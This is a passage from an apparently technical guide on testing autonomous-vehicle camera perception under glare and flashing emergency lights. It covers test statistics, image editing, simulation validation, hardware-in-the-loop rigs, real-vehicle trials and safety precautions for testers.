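The tester should set the number of runs and the number of permitted failures before testing begins. Adding runs until the result looks good enough lowers the confidence below 95%.

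Salay and colleagues calculate the margin for sampling error with a common approximation based on the normal distribution. When testing finds no failures, this formula gives a margin of zero, as if the system could never fail. The exact calculation above avoids this problem.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A ten-second recording at 30 frames a second contains 300 frames, but it counts as only one run. Each new run needs at least a new random timing between the flash and the camera's exposure. Salay and colleagues make a similar distinction between causes of missed detections. Rain may affect each frame independently, while an awkward reflection from a car's surface can persist from frame to frame.

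Treating persistent misses as independent can hide most of the risk. In one stopped-car example, an approach lasts at most 55 frames, and 14 misses can cause a crash. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the chance of 14 or more misses is about 0.08%. If it still misses 10% of frames on average, but only in blocks of 14 with at most one block per approach, 39% of approaches contain a block. A flashing or steady light is more likely to cause blocks than isolated misses.

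The 1% limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If only ten of the 300 runs used the worst light and all ten succeeded, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate under that light is below 26%. Testing each of the 36 rows in the extended grid 300 times would take 10,800 runs. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often the car encounters such lights. A car that encounters them 100 times a year could still fail about once a year.

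### Lights that nobody put on the list

One objection to listing light conditions in the requirement is that no list can be complete. A system could pass every listed test and then fail under a new type of roadwork lamp. Shahbeigi and colleagues accept that trying to specify every kind of degradation leaves "inevitable gaps", and Hawkins and colleagues consider a complete set of requirements very hard to write.

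Describing the light by measured quantities closes some of these gaps. The example requirement covers a lamp that produces 50 lux at the lens and flashes twice a second, even if the lamp was invented after the requirement was written. But a few numbers can't describe every waveform, or two lamps flashing out of step.

Engineers can also search for missing conditions systematically. Salay and colleagues suggest using CV-HAZOP, a hazard analysis for computer vision in which analysts use guide words to imagine how each step of the vision process could go wrong. For exposure control, a word such as "late" would make an analyst think of a tunnel exit. Salay and colleagues also weight each condition by how often it occurs, so omitting a rare one adds little to the estimated risk. This weighting is limited because engineers can't estimate the frequency of a condition they haven't thought of.

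Narrowing the operational design domain, as Borg and colleagues did, shortens the list but requires the car to detect when it is outside that domain. For example, a car approved only for an overhead sun has to detect when the sun is too low. Czarnecki and Salay conclude that finding truly unknown situations takes extensive validation and data collection on the road. The list therefore needs revising after each unexpected failure.

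The response rule is the best protection against a light the requirement doesn't list, because the car slows down after 1.2 seconds without a usable picture, whichever light caused the problem. The rule fails if the picture looks usable while flare hides a pedestrian, so the requirement still needs test runs with the light placed directly over the obstacle.

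## What can edited images and simulation establish?

Covering the extended grid of camera conditions would take 10,800 runs, far too many for a test track but feasible on a computer. A tester can add light to existing images, compute how light would pass through a model of the camera, or have a simulated car react to the detector's output. The table shows what each method replaces.

| Method | Light | Lens and sensor | Image processing | Car's movement |
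|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited pictures | Added to a finished picture | Real, but without the added light | Real, but without the added light | Fixed by the recording |
| Physically based simulation | Computed in real units | Modelled | Modelled | Usually fixed in advance |
| Closed-loop simulation | Computed, often simplified | Modelled | Modelled | Responds to detections |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Computed in real time | Modelled | Real control unit | Can respond to detections |

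### Adding light to recorded pictures

The simplest edit raises every pixel value and cuts off anything above 255, the highest value in an ordinary 8-bit picture. A glare edit does this mainly around one point. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, placed a round bright patch at a random position in each picture:

new value = old value + α × 255 × exp(−s² / 2r²), limited to 255

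Here s is the distance from the centre of the patch in pixels, r sets its size (150 to 300 pixels) and α sets its strength (1.0 to 1.5). With α = 1 and r = 200, the edit adds 255 to the pixel value at the centre, 155 at 200 pixels away and 35 at 400 pixels away. A grey area with a value of 100 therefore turns white within about 200 pixels of the centre and loses any detail there.

The researchers tested five vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. On questions from French driving theory tests, the glare changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. On questions about which objects were present, how many there were and where they were, one model's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 29.5%, while another's rose slightly. A model can answer some driving theory questions with little information from the image, because they depend partly on knowledge of the rules,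 so a blinding test needs questions about the obstacle itself.

More elaborate edits paste ready-made streaks and halos over the lamps in a picture. *FlareX* combines pasted flare with flare rendered in three-dimensional scenes. To make a steady flare flash, the tester can vary its strength from frame to frame according to how much each pulse overlaps each exposure. The tester can then check the edited video against recordings of real emergency lights, since the detector's confidence should dip at a similar rate and depth in both. Feldman and colleagues point out that earlier flare research dealt with single pictures and steady lamps, so it offers little guidance on how flare changes during a flash.

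### Increasing the strength until detection fails

Testers can use edited pictures to find the strength at which a weather or lighting effect makes a detector fail, as Pettersen and Zhu proposed in February 2026. They raised the strength of each effect from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025 and compared each result with the detector's result for the original picture. The picture's first failure coefficient is the lowest strength that changes the object's class or makes the new box overlap the original one too little. For example, if a detector reports a car up to a strength of 0.500 and a truck at 0.525, the coefficient is 0.525.

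The average strength of lighting change that the detectors withstood differed greatly. Full brightening did not change Faster R-CNN's result for any of the 100 pictures, while the two YOLO detectors failed at average strengths of 24% and 25%. With sun flare, the YOLO detectors failed at averages of 50.4% and 52.7%. All four detectors withstood darkening up to an average strength of at least 88.5%.

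Changing the brightness of edited pictures appeared not to affect Faster R-CNN, but in Feldman and colleagues' recordings, one set of real emergency lights pushed a fifth of its confidence scores below 0.4. Faster R-CNN still did better than YOLO on their footage of real emergency vehicles, as it had on the edited pictures. This agreement is only weak support for using edited pictures to rank detectors, because the two studies used different pictures and partly different versions of the detectors.

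Three features of the method can make a detector look safer than it is:

- The score is an average. The failure points of one detector in fog had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With a bell-shaped spread of that size, about one picture in six would fail more than 25 points below the average.
- The method considers only the object the detector recognises best. If a picture contains a bus and a pedestrian, the pedestrian can disappear without causing a failure.
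- The reference is the detector's own result for the original picture, so an obstacle that it missed from the start never counts.

The editing itself can also make detectors fail. With snow, the confidence of all the detectors dropped sharply at the first step, then gradually recovered even as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu attribute such jumps to the editing software. If several unrelated detectors fail at the same step, the tester should check the edited picture before blaming the detectors. Detectors trained on edited pictures also call for caution, because they may have learned to cope with flare added by the software but not with flare from the sun.

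### What an edited picture leaves out

According to *ISETHDR*, lamps in night-time driving scenes can be 10,000 to a million times as bright as the dark areas. An 8-bit picture records every saturated lamp as 255, however bright it was, so the strength of a flare pasted onto the picture is a guess. The flare's shape may also be wrong, because each point on a lamp's surface produces its own flare pattern, and a wide headlamp produces the sum of these patterns.

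Editing glare into a stored picture also removes too little detail outside the white area. Suppose a pixel showing the road collects 100 electrons and one showing a pedestrian's coat collects 80. The random variation in each count, or noise, is roughly the square root of the count, about 10 electrons, so the difference of 20 is twice the noise. If glare adds 900 electrons to both pixels, the difference is still 20 but the noise rises to about 32, and the coat is hard to distinguish from the road. Adding the same brightness to a stored picture leaves the noise at its old level, so the detector has an easier task than it would in real glare.

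An edited recording also lacks the camera's reaction over time. A camera would shorten its exposure after the first bright frame, but in a recording every exposure is already fixed. The separate exposures that an HDR camera merged are usually gone too, so an edit cannot introduce inconsistencies between them.

In *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025) avoided the limits of a single fixed exposure by cycling their camera through six exposure times, from 1 to 32 milliseconds. They recorded routes totalling 13.4 kilometres. When an exposure control selects 9 milliseconds, the software can convert the 8-millisecond picture's pixel values to amounts of light, multiply them by 9/8 and convert them back to pixel values. The simulated pictures differed from real ones by a root-mean-square error of less than 1.78%. This allowed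 the researchers to test eight exposure controls on the same recorded drives.

This method works for tunnels and low sun, where the light hardly changes during an exposure, but it fails for short flashes. If a 1-millisecond exposure captures a whole 1-millisecond flash, scaling the image to simulate a 9-millisecond exposure makes the flash nine times too bright.

The limits of the original camera also affect more advanced methods. *VisionSIM* (2026) simulates several kinds of sensor, some from ordinary video, and attributes part of the error in one of the video-based simulations to the camera that recorded the video. *Sun Off, Lights On* (2024) avoids some of these limits by estimating a scene's three-dimensional shape and materials from a daytime photograph, then tracing light from street lamps and headlights through a simulated night version of the scene. Unlike a pasted flare, these lamps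 light the road and the people on it, but the materials are still estimated from a single picture.

### Simulating light, lens and sensor

Physically based simulation starts from a virtual scene in which each lamp has a known output and each surface reflects a known share of the light. Software traces the light to the lens, spreads it according to a model of the optics and converts it into electrons at each pixel. It then adds noise and caps the signal at the most each pixel can hold.

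Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*, tested such a simulation in a laboratory. They built a small box with coloured walls and a lamp on top, photographed it with a Google Pixel 4a phone, and simulated the same box and phone. The table shows how well the simulated images matched the photographs.

| Property | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Blur and depth of field | Within a few per cent |
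| Colour response | Within 8.9%, after correcting the published sensor data |
| Noise | Closely similar at all the brightness levels compared |
| Loss of brightness towards the edge | About 60% in the model, 70% in the real camera |

The last error means the edge of the simulated picture was about a third too bright. The researchers suspect that the tiny lenses on top of the pixels, for which they had no data, caused the error. They used the measured values in the rest of the work.

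These errors are small, but the test provides little evidence about blinding. The lamp saturated both the real and the simulated pictures, as it should, but the researchers did not measure the stray light around it. In one of the colour comparisons, most pixel values were low. The researchers also compared only the sensor's nearly unprocessed data, because the phone's later processing is proprietary.

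*ISETHDR* applied the same phone model to night driving and compared simulated scenes with similar street photographs taken at exposures of 5 to 40 milliseconds. The flare and saturated areas were similar in extent in the photographs and simulations, and at the longest exposure headlight flare hid much of a rider in both. The paper gives no error figure for this comparison because measuring the light at every point of a moving night scene is impractical.

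The lens model includes light scattered by dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture, but not reflections between the lens surfaces. Any two surfaces typically reflect less than a ten-thousandth of a lamp's light onto the sensor, but even that could matter at night. If the lamp is 100,000 times as bright as the road and the reflection is as concentrated as the lamp's own image, a reflection with a ten-thousandth of the lamp's light would be ten times as bright as the road.

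*ISETHDR* also varies the lighting without rendering the scene again for each change. Light from separate lamps adds up, so the software renders each scene four times, once each for the sky, the headlights, the street lamps and all other lights, and then combines the results in any proportion. A tester could render a beacon separately and vary its share over time to follow a measured flash. However, the published scenes are static, so they can't show an approach to the beacon.

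Many researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems* (Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues, 2026) compared CARLA's default camera with a real one, using standard test charts and an exact virtual copy of a driving scene. When a neural network was tested on detecting a pedestrian dummy at distances from 5 to 100 metres, it was more confident with the default simulated camera than with the real one. An improved camera model brought the images' contrast and response to light much closer to reality.

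Overconfidence of this kind can reverse the result of a blinding test. Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian a confidence score of 0.55 with the real camera and 0.75 in the simulator, and glare lowers both scores by 0.1. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector misses the pedestrian with the real camera but still detects them in the simulator.

Validating a simulator under one kind of light doesn't show that it is accurate under another. Ulreich, Moser and colleagues (2023), in *Luminance Simulation in CARLA under Cloud Coverage*, checked how bright CARLA's scenes are under clouds, without the direct sun that causes the worst glare. Commercial suppliers also offer glare models. *Is this Real-Life?*, an article from dSPACE, which makes simulation and test equipment, describes physical sensor models that reproduce glare and can produce raw sensor data. The draft standard ISO/DIS 11010-2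 gives buyers common terms for comparing sensor models, but buyers still need error figures for glare.

### Letting the simulated car react

A closed-loop simulation repeats a cycle many times a second. It renders an image, runs the detector and tracker, uses the planning software to determine whether to brake or steer, and moves the car. The next image shows the scene from the car's new position, so a missed detection can affect all later cycles.

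For example, a car travels at 25 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 100 metres away that carries a steady 1,000-candela lamp. If the system detects the vehicle at once, takes half a second to apply the brakes and slows at 6 m/s², the car is 51 metres away after 2.4 seconds, and the lamp produces 0.39 lux at the lens. If the lamp has blinded the camera and the car does not brake, it is 40 metres away after the same time, and the lamp produces 0.63 lux. The missed detection exposes the camera to about 60% more light at that point, which may prolong the blinding. A recorded video can't reproduce this effect because it would continue at the original speed whatever the detector did.

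Rendering every picture is slow, so some closed-loop tests replace the camera and detector with a statistical model of their errors. In such a model, the system might miss 10% of vehicles at 60 metres. For blinding, the model also has to reproduce how the misses cluster, or the simulated car will look much safer than the real one.

### Feeding simulated images to a real control unit

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the car's real control unit processes simulated images. IPG Automotive, a maker of simulation software, describes equipment that replaces the camera's image sensor and sends simulated images directly to the control unit. The unit's proprietary software runs unchanged and at its normal speed, so the tester doesn't have to guess how it works.

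The simulated sensor has to respond to the control unit's exposure commands. Otherwise, when the unit shortens the exposure, the next image is as bright as before and the measured recovery time is meaningless. Some sensors combine several exposures into one HDR image on the chip, before the data reach the control unit. The equipment bypasses that step, so the simulator has to reproduce it.

Speed is a bigger problem. Simulating a camera that records 30 frames a second in real time requires a new picture every 33 milliseconds. Lyu and colleagues took 15 hours to render their box on a 40-core computer. They expected a newer program and a graphics card to cut this to about 1.5 hours, which is still about 160,000 times too slow. A driving camera has fewer pixels than the phone and tolerates more rendering noise, but real-time simulators still have to simplify the light. They may simplify the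 scattering in the lens, which a glare test needs. Rendering the pictures in advance avoids this, but then they can't change when the car brakes.

### Why a screen can't replace the sun

A tester who can't access the camera's data connection can place a screen in front of the lens, which keeps the real lens, sensor and exposure control in the test, but the screen can't match the sun's brightness. The sun's disc has a luminance of about 1.6 billion candela per square metre, while a bright monitor reaches about 1,000. A sun drawn on the monitor at its true apparent size of half a degree gives about 0.07 lux at the lens, compared with about 100,000 lux from the real sun.

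A completely white screen is also far too dim. A monitor with an area of 0.15 square metres produces at most about 600 lux at a lens half a metre away. Its light also comes from the whole screen rather than from one small point, so it produces different flare.

Dimming the rest of the scene to keep it in proportion to the glare doesn't work either. A sunlit road with a luminance of 5,000 candela per square metre would have to be displayed at about 0.003, which is darker than black on an ordinary LCD monitor. The camera would also respond to the dark picture with a long exposure and high gain, the opposite of what it does in sunlight.

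### Thousands of runs and the worst timing

Simulation is most useful when a test needs many combinations of conditions. Eight light levels, five flash rates, ten phases, six lamp positions, four levels of surrounding light and three obstacles give 28,800 runs. If each run lasts ten seconds and the simulation keeps up with real time, one computer finishes in 80 hours. A track team that needs five minutes for each run would take 2,400 hours. Testing with edited images can be even faster. Pettersen and Zhu tested four detectors on 57,400 edited images within 11 hours on a single desktop computer.

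A simulator can also repeat a run exactly but with the lamp switched off, so any difference in the result comes from the lamp and not from a passing cloud or a slightly different approach. Simulated collisions injure no one, so the tester can let the car hit a simulated pedestrian, record the impact speed and run the test again.

Because runs can be repeated exactly, a tester can search for the worst timing. In the example requirement, a flash lasts up to 0.8 seconds. The tester can first start it long before the obstacle comes within range, then start it 0.1 seconds later on each run, and finally use smaller steps around the run in which the car stopped latest. With more variables, an algorithm can choose each new scene based on earlier results. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) uses this kind of search on rendered images of car interiors.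 A search also tends to find simulator errors, since a badly rendered scene can look like a severe failure. The worst cases therefore need checking before anyone changes the system in response.

Testers should list results by condition, because an average over many ordinary scenes would hide a serious blinding problem as easily as it hides an improvement. In *ISETHDR*, for example, a sensor with a large and a small light-collecting element in each pixel made a motorcyclist in headlight flare easier to see. Across all 2,000 scenes, however, the detection score for cars stayed at 0.39 and the score for people rose only from 0.224 to 0.244.

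### Where a simulator has to guess

The camera's image processing is the hardest part to model because manufacturers keep it secret. Domeke and colleagues used simulation to compare many arrangements of light and camera, then tested real cameras. The same kind of pulses darkened the image on some cameras and brightened it on others. A simulation with only one method of merging exposures into an HDR image could not have predicted both effects. Simulation is less uncertain for a steady light on a camera without HDR, though noise reduction and contrast adjustment can still change the result.

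The amount of stray light from a car's windscreen depends on the windscreen's condition. A simulator can add dust and scratches, but the tester has to choose how much to add. Since a fingerprint on a lens can increase flare tenfold, two reasonable choices may give opposite results. The tester can run a clean version and a dirty one. If the dirty version is dirty enough, the real car's behaviour probably lies between the two.

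The third weakness is that a simple model records the maximum value once a pixel is full and ignores the excess light. In some real sensors, the excess charge spills into neighbouring pixels or leaves a trace in the next frame, which can hide an obstacle beside the lamp. Validation in ordinary light can't reveal this error, even if the model is accurate at low pixel values.

### Measuring agreement with reality

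Comparing real and simulated pictures pixel by pixel works badly because shifting the camera by a millimetre changes thousands of pixels. Lyu and colleagues compared blur, noise and colour instead. NVIDIA, which makes a driving simulator, recommends first checking the simulated camera's position and direction, then checking that its calibration matches the real camera's. For blinding, the tester also needs to photograph a lamp of known intensity and compare the results with the simulation: how far the glare spreads, how much contrast remains at the obstacle, and how many frames the exposure takes to settle.

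The next step is to compare detections in rendered and real pictures. The study of car interiors recreated some of its rendered scenes in a real car, which gave 53 pairs of pictures. The tested system's results agreed in 89% of the comparisons. The disagreements often involved low contrast, such as a black seat belt on a black shirt. Glare lowers contrast, so agreement may be lower in a blinding test.

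Overall agreement can also be high when a simulator misses every failure. If a real system loses the obstacle in 10 of 100 runs and the simulated one never does, they agree in 90% of runs, but the simulation reproduces none of the dangerous cases. It is more useful to report how many real failures also occur in simulation and how many simulated failures also occur in reality.

A single measure isn't enough to compare simulated and real confidence scores either. *Evaluation of Perception Sensor Model Performance in Simulation based on Experimental Findings* (2023) recommends measuring both correlation and offset. If the simulated scores are always exactly 0.2 higher than the real ones, the correlation is perfect, but the real scores may fall below the detection threshold while the simulated ones stay above it.

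Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real driving pictures with synthetic versions of the same scenes. For each picture, they looked for a small change that would shift a driving system's output by a set amount. The changed pixels show which parts of the picture mattered most to that output. If these parts differ between the real and synthetic versions, the system may have reached the same answer for different reasons.

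The study covered three systems, one that predicts the steering angle and two that mark the road area and the lane lines. In 60 pairs of pictures from scenes not used to train the image generators, how closely a system's outputs agreed for the two pictures had almost no correlation with how much the parts it relied on differed (−0.07 to −0.02). None of these systems detects obstacles, and the method shows only approximately what a network uses, but the result is a reason to check why a detection failed in simulation. A system might miss a pedestrian on a real road because of low contrast but fail in simulation because the rendered flare has an unnatural edge, and a countermeasure for one problem would not help with the other.

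Vehicle behaviour is the last level. The tester drives a few scenarios on a track, repeats them in simulation with the same speed and light, and compares when the car confirms the obstacle, when it brakes and where it stops. The differences show how close to a limit the simulation can be trusted. If simulated and real confirmation times differ by up to 0.3 seconds, a simulated time of 0.6 seconds is comfortably within the 1.2-second limit in the example requirement, but one of 1.1 seconds could mean either a pass or a failure on the road.

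## When are tests with real lights, cameras and vehicles needed?

Simulation is enough when its known error is too small to change the decision. Developers can reject a design without a real test if it fails in simulation by far more than that error. A simulated pass needs more care, because the simulator may leave out a fault that would make the design fail in a real test.

Tests with real vehicles are more realistic than simulation but more expensive, less safe, less flexible, slower and harder to repeat, according to *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences. The survey puts the price of a self-driving research vehicle at about $250,000.

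They also compared simulated detection results with those from 20 real drives towards an altered stop sign. The average correlation was 0.75, and the lowest was 0.62. They consider this sufficient for their security research. However, a correlation of 0.75 means that the simulation accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the real results, and the comparison used printed signs, not bright light.

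### When a simulated pass is not enough

Testers should doubt a simulated pass if the camera's image processing is closed, because a generic model may behave differently. In Domeke and colleagues' simulation, each increase in lamp strength darkened the night-time picture further. Real cameras showed no such steady trend. The change in brightness was largest at the middle lamp setting on a phone, but smallest at that setting on a Raspberry Pi camera.

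A software update causes the same problem for a camera that has already passed, because it may change the exposure control or how the camera merges HDR exposures. The team can repeat a small, fixed set of bench tests after each update and compare the results with the earlier ones.

A real test is also necessary if the light is stronger than any the team used to validate its camera model. For example, a model that matches the real camera at up to 20 lux may still be wrong at 115 lux, where more pixels are saturated and charge may spill into their neighbours. The team can check this with a few bench measurements at 115 lux, without a car.

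Timing errors matter most for short pulses. If a simulated exposure starts 1 millisecond too late, it can miss a 1-millisecond pulse that the real camera would record. In an HDR camera, the same error can move the pulse from one exposure to the next. A 1-millisecond error hardly matters for a 200-millisecond flash.

The windscreen, the camera's mounting and dirt add stray light that varies from car to car. A bench test of the bare camera leaves this out, so the tester needs the complete car, or at least a piece of its windscreen in front of the lens.

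A real test is also worth the cost when the simulated result differs from the pass limit by less than the simulator's error. If the manufacturer claims that the car brakes or warns the driver in time, detecting the obstacle in simulation supports only part of that claim, because braking also depends on the tracker, the radar, the rules for when to act, the tyres and the road.

### Does a missed obstacle lead to a crash?

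Shen and colleagues object to judging a driving system by its detector's errors alone. The missed object may still be too far away to matter, or the tracker may keep following it through the missed frames. They cite an estimate that an attack can fool a detector up to 98% of the time without affecting the tracker's results.

They illustrated the objection in a simulator, using three printed patterns that hide stop signs from detectors. The car approached at 10 to 30 miles per hour (16 to 48 km/h) in different weather and light. One pattern hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it made the car overrun the stop line only at 10 miles per hour. The other two patterns never made the car overrun the line. In the other runs, the car stopped because its tracker had found the sign from farther away and had not yet dropped it.

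The slowest approach was the most dangerous because the car spent longer near the sign, so the tracker had time to drop it. A blinding test run only at the highest speed could miss the same kind of failure.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used real pictures to compare detector errors with driving errors. They filmed stop signs with and without adversarial patterns at distances from 45 to 4 metres, calculated how often each detector found the sign, and made a simulated car miss it at the same rates. The patterns fooled the detectors about 45% of the time on average, and the most effective one did so 71% of the time. However, no simulated car overran the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

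The detection rates at different distances explain why. With one pattern, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. At 30 miles per hour, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures about 11 frames over those five metres, so the detector would find the sign in about ten. The car needed about 15 metres to brake, so the detector found the sign just in time.

The researchers then redesigned the patterns to account for the whole driving system, and the share of runs in which the car overran the line rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier misses had mostly occurred at distances where they did no harm, so the earlier result did not show that the system could tolerate missed detections in general.

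Tests on commercial cars gave a similar result. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published patterns on four car models. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. Their overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But one attack worked every time on a commercial system, although its original paper had reported a success rate below 20% against unfamiliar detectors.

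The researchers found that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, whereas a tracker typically drops an object within three seconds. If a car stored parked vehicles in the same way, a short flash after the first detection would do little harm. However, the study covered only signs, and such a memory would also preserve a false detection caused by flare.

Two further studies show that scores can make a detector look either less safe or safer than it is. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, 65% to 93% of errors on recorded drives fell below the study's thresholds for critical errors. One detector missed a vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, but the car never needed to brake harder than a moderate 2.4 m/s² during that time. Conversely, *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for detectors,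 warns that a system with high overall scores can still make errors that could lead to severe accidents.

The objection is weaker for blinding than for printed patterns, because a lamp can hide an obstacle before the system starts tracking it. The 2023 study also removed detections at random, which understates the effect of a flash that removes ten in a row. A system-level trial therefore needs some runs with obstacles the system is not yet tracking.

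The trial should also record the camera images, detections, tracks and brake command, all timestamped from the same clock. If the car stops in time, these records show whether the camera still detected the obstacle, the tracker kept following it while detections were missing, or the radar found it. Without them, a pass by a car with radar is little evidence of how a version without radar would perform.

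### Five kinds of trial

The table lists the trials from cheapest to most expensive.

| Trial | What testers control | What they measure | How they calibrate the light at the lens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical bench | Angle, strength, colour and timing of a calibrated source | Stray light, saturation, exposure recovery | Meter or photodiode in the lens position before the camera goes in | Effects of the car's glass, real scenes or driving |
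| Whole camera in a dark chamber | Lamp, target and background light | Final picture, and detections if available | Meter in the lens position, with each lamp on in turn | Full distances, the approach, the installed windscreen |
| Parked car outdoors | Positions of car, lamp and obstacle | Picture, detections, warnings on the display | Meter beside the lens, behind the windscreen | How the view changes on the approach; braking |
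| Moving car on a closed track | Speed, path, lamp and dummy obstacle | Detection distance, braking, stopping position | Meter readings at marked distances, then a photodiode during each run | Variety of real obstacles and traffic; rare failures |
| Recorded driving on public roads | Route and time of day | Frequency of bright lights, dropouts, driver interventions | Calibrated photodiode beside the lens throughout the drive | The same scene without the light |

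Bench tests are the best way to find out why a camera fails, because the tester can change one property of the light at a time. Kühr and colleagues built an open-source testbed that gives researchers access to settings from the sensor to the final software. They criticise earlier studies for relying on simulation or using phones and semi-professional cameras. Even if a research testbed explains how a fault arises, testers need the production camera to find out whether a product has it.

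A dark chamber is usually too short to place a lamp 50 metres from the camera, but a scale model can reproduce much of the effect. At 5 metres, a tenth of the distance, a lamp with a tenth of the width and a hundredth of the luminous intensity has the same apparent size and luminance as the full-size lamp and produces the same illuminance at the lens. The obstacle must also be a tenth of its full size. The camera must still be in focus at 5 metres, and the walls must be dark enough not to reflect the lamp's light onto the scene.

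Domeke and colleagues used floor markings to keep the positions the same for every camera, and measured both the surrounding light and the light from the comparison lamp at the camera. Because they tested complete devices, they also saw the Wyze camera switch on its own lamp, which a simulation of the picture alone would have missed.

Testing with a parked car adds the real windscreen and full distances. Its main weakness is that the tester may not be able to see what the software does, as in Feldman and colleagues' Tesla recordings. Some driver assistance functions also work only above a minimum speed, so the light may not be the cause of a missing warning in a parked car.

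*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* gives an example of measuring detection from a moving car. Driving robots controlled the test car, and satellite positioning located it and the target to within about 2 centimetres. The researchers recorded the objects reported by a production-grade camera and radar, matched them to the target's true position, and calculated the detection rate for each 10-metre range of distance. The camera did much worse at night, while the radar was hardly affected.

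The study covers only detection and warns against extending its conclusions to whole vehicles. It also notes that manufacturers train their detectors on real cars and people, so a detector may fail to recognise a dummy with an unusual colour or shape even in good light. Runs with the blinding lights off are therefore essential.

The runs with the lights off must use the same layout as those with the lights on, with the lamp in place but switched off. Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that small changes, such as placing traffic cones beside the car's path, greatly reduced some cars' braking performance. A team that set out cones only for the runs with flashing lights could mistake the effect of the cones for blinding.

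Public roads provide the real mix of lamps, weather and dirty windscreens, but testers can't choose the conditions. SIP-adus (2023), a Japanese research programme on automated driving, gives this and the enormous time that real-vehicle testing takes as reasons for developing sensor simulation. If a car encounters flashing lights 100 times a year, collecting 300 encounters with one car takes three years, and few of them will include an obstacle in the lane. Road recordings are better for finding lights that testers have overlooked, which they can then reproduce on a track.

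### Sun and weather

Tests with a low sun are hard to repeat because the sun moves. At 50 degrees north around the equinox, it takes about half an hour to sink from 10 to 5 degrees above the horizon, while its compass direction changes by about 6 degrees. At five minutes per run, a team can do six runs in an evening, so 299 runs would take 50 clear evenings. The point where the sun sets also moves by about 4 degrees a week at that time of year, so a straight track faces the low sun for only a few weeks.

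Thin cloud can weaken the sun within seconds, so the team should record the illuminance at the lens during every run. It should decide beforehand which range of values makes a run valid. Otherwise, it might discard runs because it dislikes the results. Palao and colleagues write that Euro NCAP relies on manufacturers' field data for sun glare instead of testing it on a track. Headlight glare is easier to repeat because a parked car can produce it, as in the layouts in Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026).

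Night tests depend less on the time, but a wet road reflects the lamps and lengthens the braking distance. Moonlight also matters on an unlit track, because a full moon can add up to about 0.3 lux, roughly as much as a beacon at the UN night-time limit produces at 50 metres. Alternating runs with the lights on and off ensures that dew, cloud and moonlight affect both sets of runs about equally.

Indoor halls avoid most of these problems. The Japan Automobile Research Institute's *Specific Environment Area* describes the institute's 200-metre, three-lane hall, which can reproduce rain, fog, backlighting and evening light. The French research project PRISSMA lists seven facilities in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States that can produce controlled bad weather.

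The length of the hall limits the speed of indoor tests. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² needs 104 metres to reach 25 m/s. In a 200-metre hall, that leaves 96 metres, less than the 100-metre detection distance in the example requirement. The same car needs only 38 metres to reach 15 m/s, which leaves plenty of room to detect an obstacle and brake.

### Protecting eyes and bystanders

A lux reading can't show whether a lamp is safe to look at. Eye damage depends on the wavelength, the size of the source and the length of exposure, and an infrared source can be dangerous even at close to zero lux. People don't blink or look away from infrared light because they can't see it. Before the trial, a specialist should assess every source against lamp and laser safety standards, at the closest distance anyone could reach. Ordinary vehicle lamps are the better choice for outdoor tests. If a test needs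 a laser, it should be used in an enclosed bench that switches the beam off when someone opens it.

Flashing light can also trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, particularly at about 3 to 30 flashes a second. Staff and visitors need to know this before they agree to take part. The team should keep the light away from public roads, homes and aircraft. They should also warn the local police, since passers-by may mistake the test for a real emergency.

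Neither of the two main studies of flashing light involved public traffic. Feldman and colleagues ran their experiments on university premises with official approval. Domeke and colleagues did not interfere with open traffic and obtained consent from the pedestrians they filmed.

On a track, the lamp dazzles the safety driver as well as the camera, so the driver can't be the only protection against a collision. The obstacle should be a soft dummy with no person near it, and a driving robot should brake if the car passes a fixed point without braking. At 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 52 metres to stop, so it has failed the test if it has not started braking by 50 metres from the obstacle. A robot that reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can still stop the car in about 47 metres, so having it take over at that point prevents a collision without changing the result.

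### A worked campaign: a stopped car behind flashing lights

Suppose an unlit car has stopped in the lane on a dark road. A police car with flashing lights stands on the shoulder, 10 metres closer to the approaching test car, so the camera has to find the stopped car behind the lights. As in the example requirement, the test car travels at 25 m/s and must have a confirmed track within 1.2 seconds of coming within 100 metres of the obstacle. Its camera records 30 frames a second, and its tracker needs four consecutive detections to confirm a track. The results below are invented.

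In simulation, the team tests six peak intensities, doubling from 1,500 to 48,000 candela, at one, two and four flashes a second. The lamp is on for 40% of each cycle. The team runs each combination with a clean and a dirty windscreen, using ten different start times for the flashes. The 360 runs take ten seconds each, or an hour in total.

During the 1.2 seconds that matter, the lamp is 90 to 60 metres away, and even the strongest lamp produces only about 6 to 13 lux at the lens. The highest level in the requirement, 115 lux, would occur only when the car was much closer and could no longer stop in time. Testing this scenario at 115 lux from the start would therefore be unrealistically severe.

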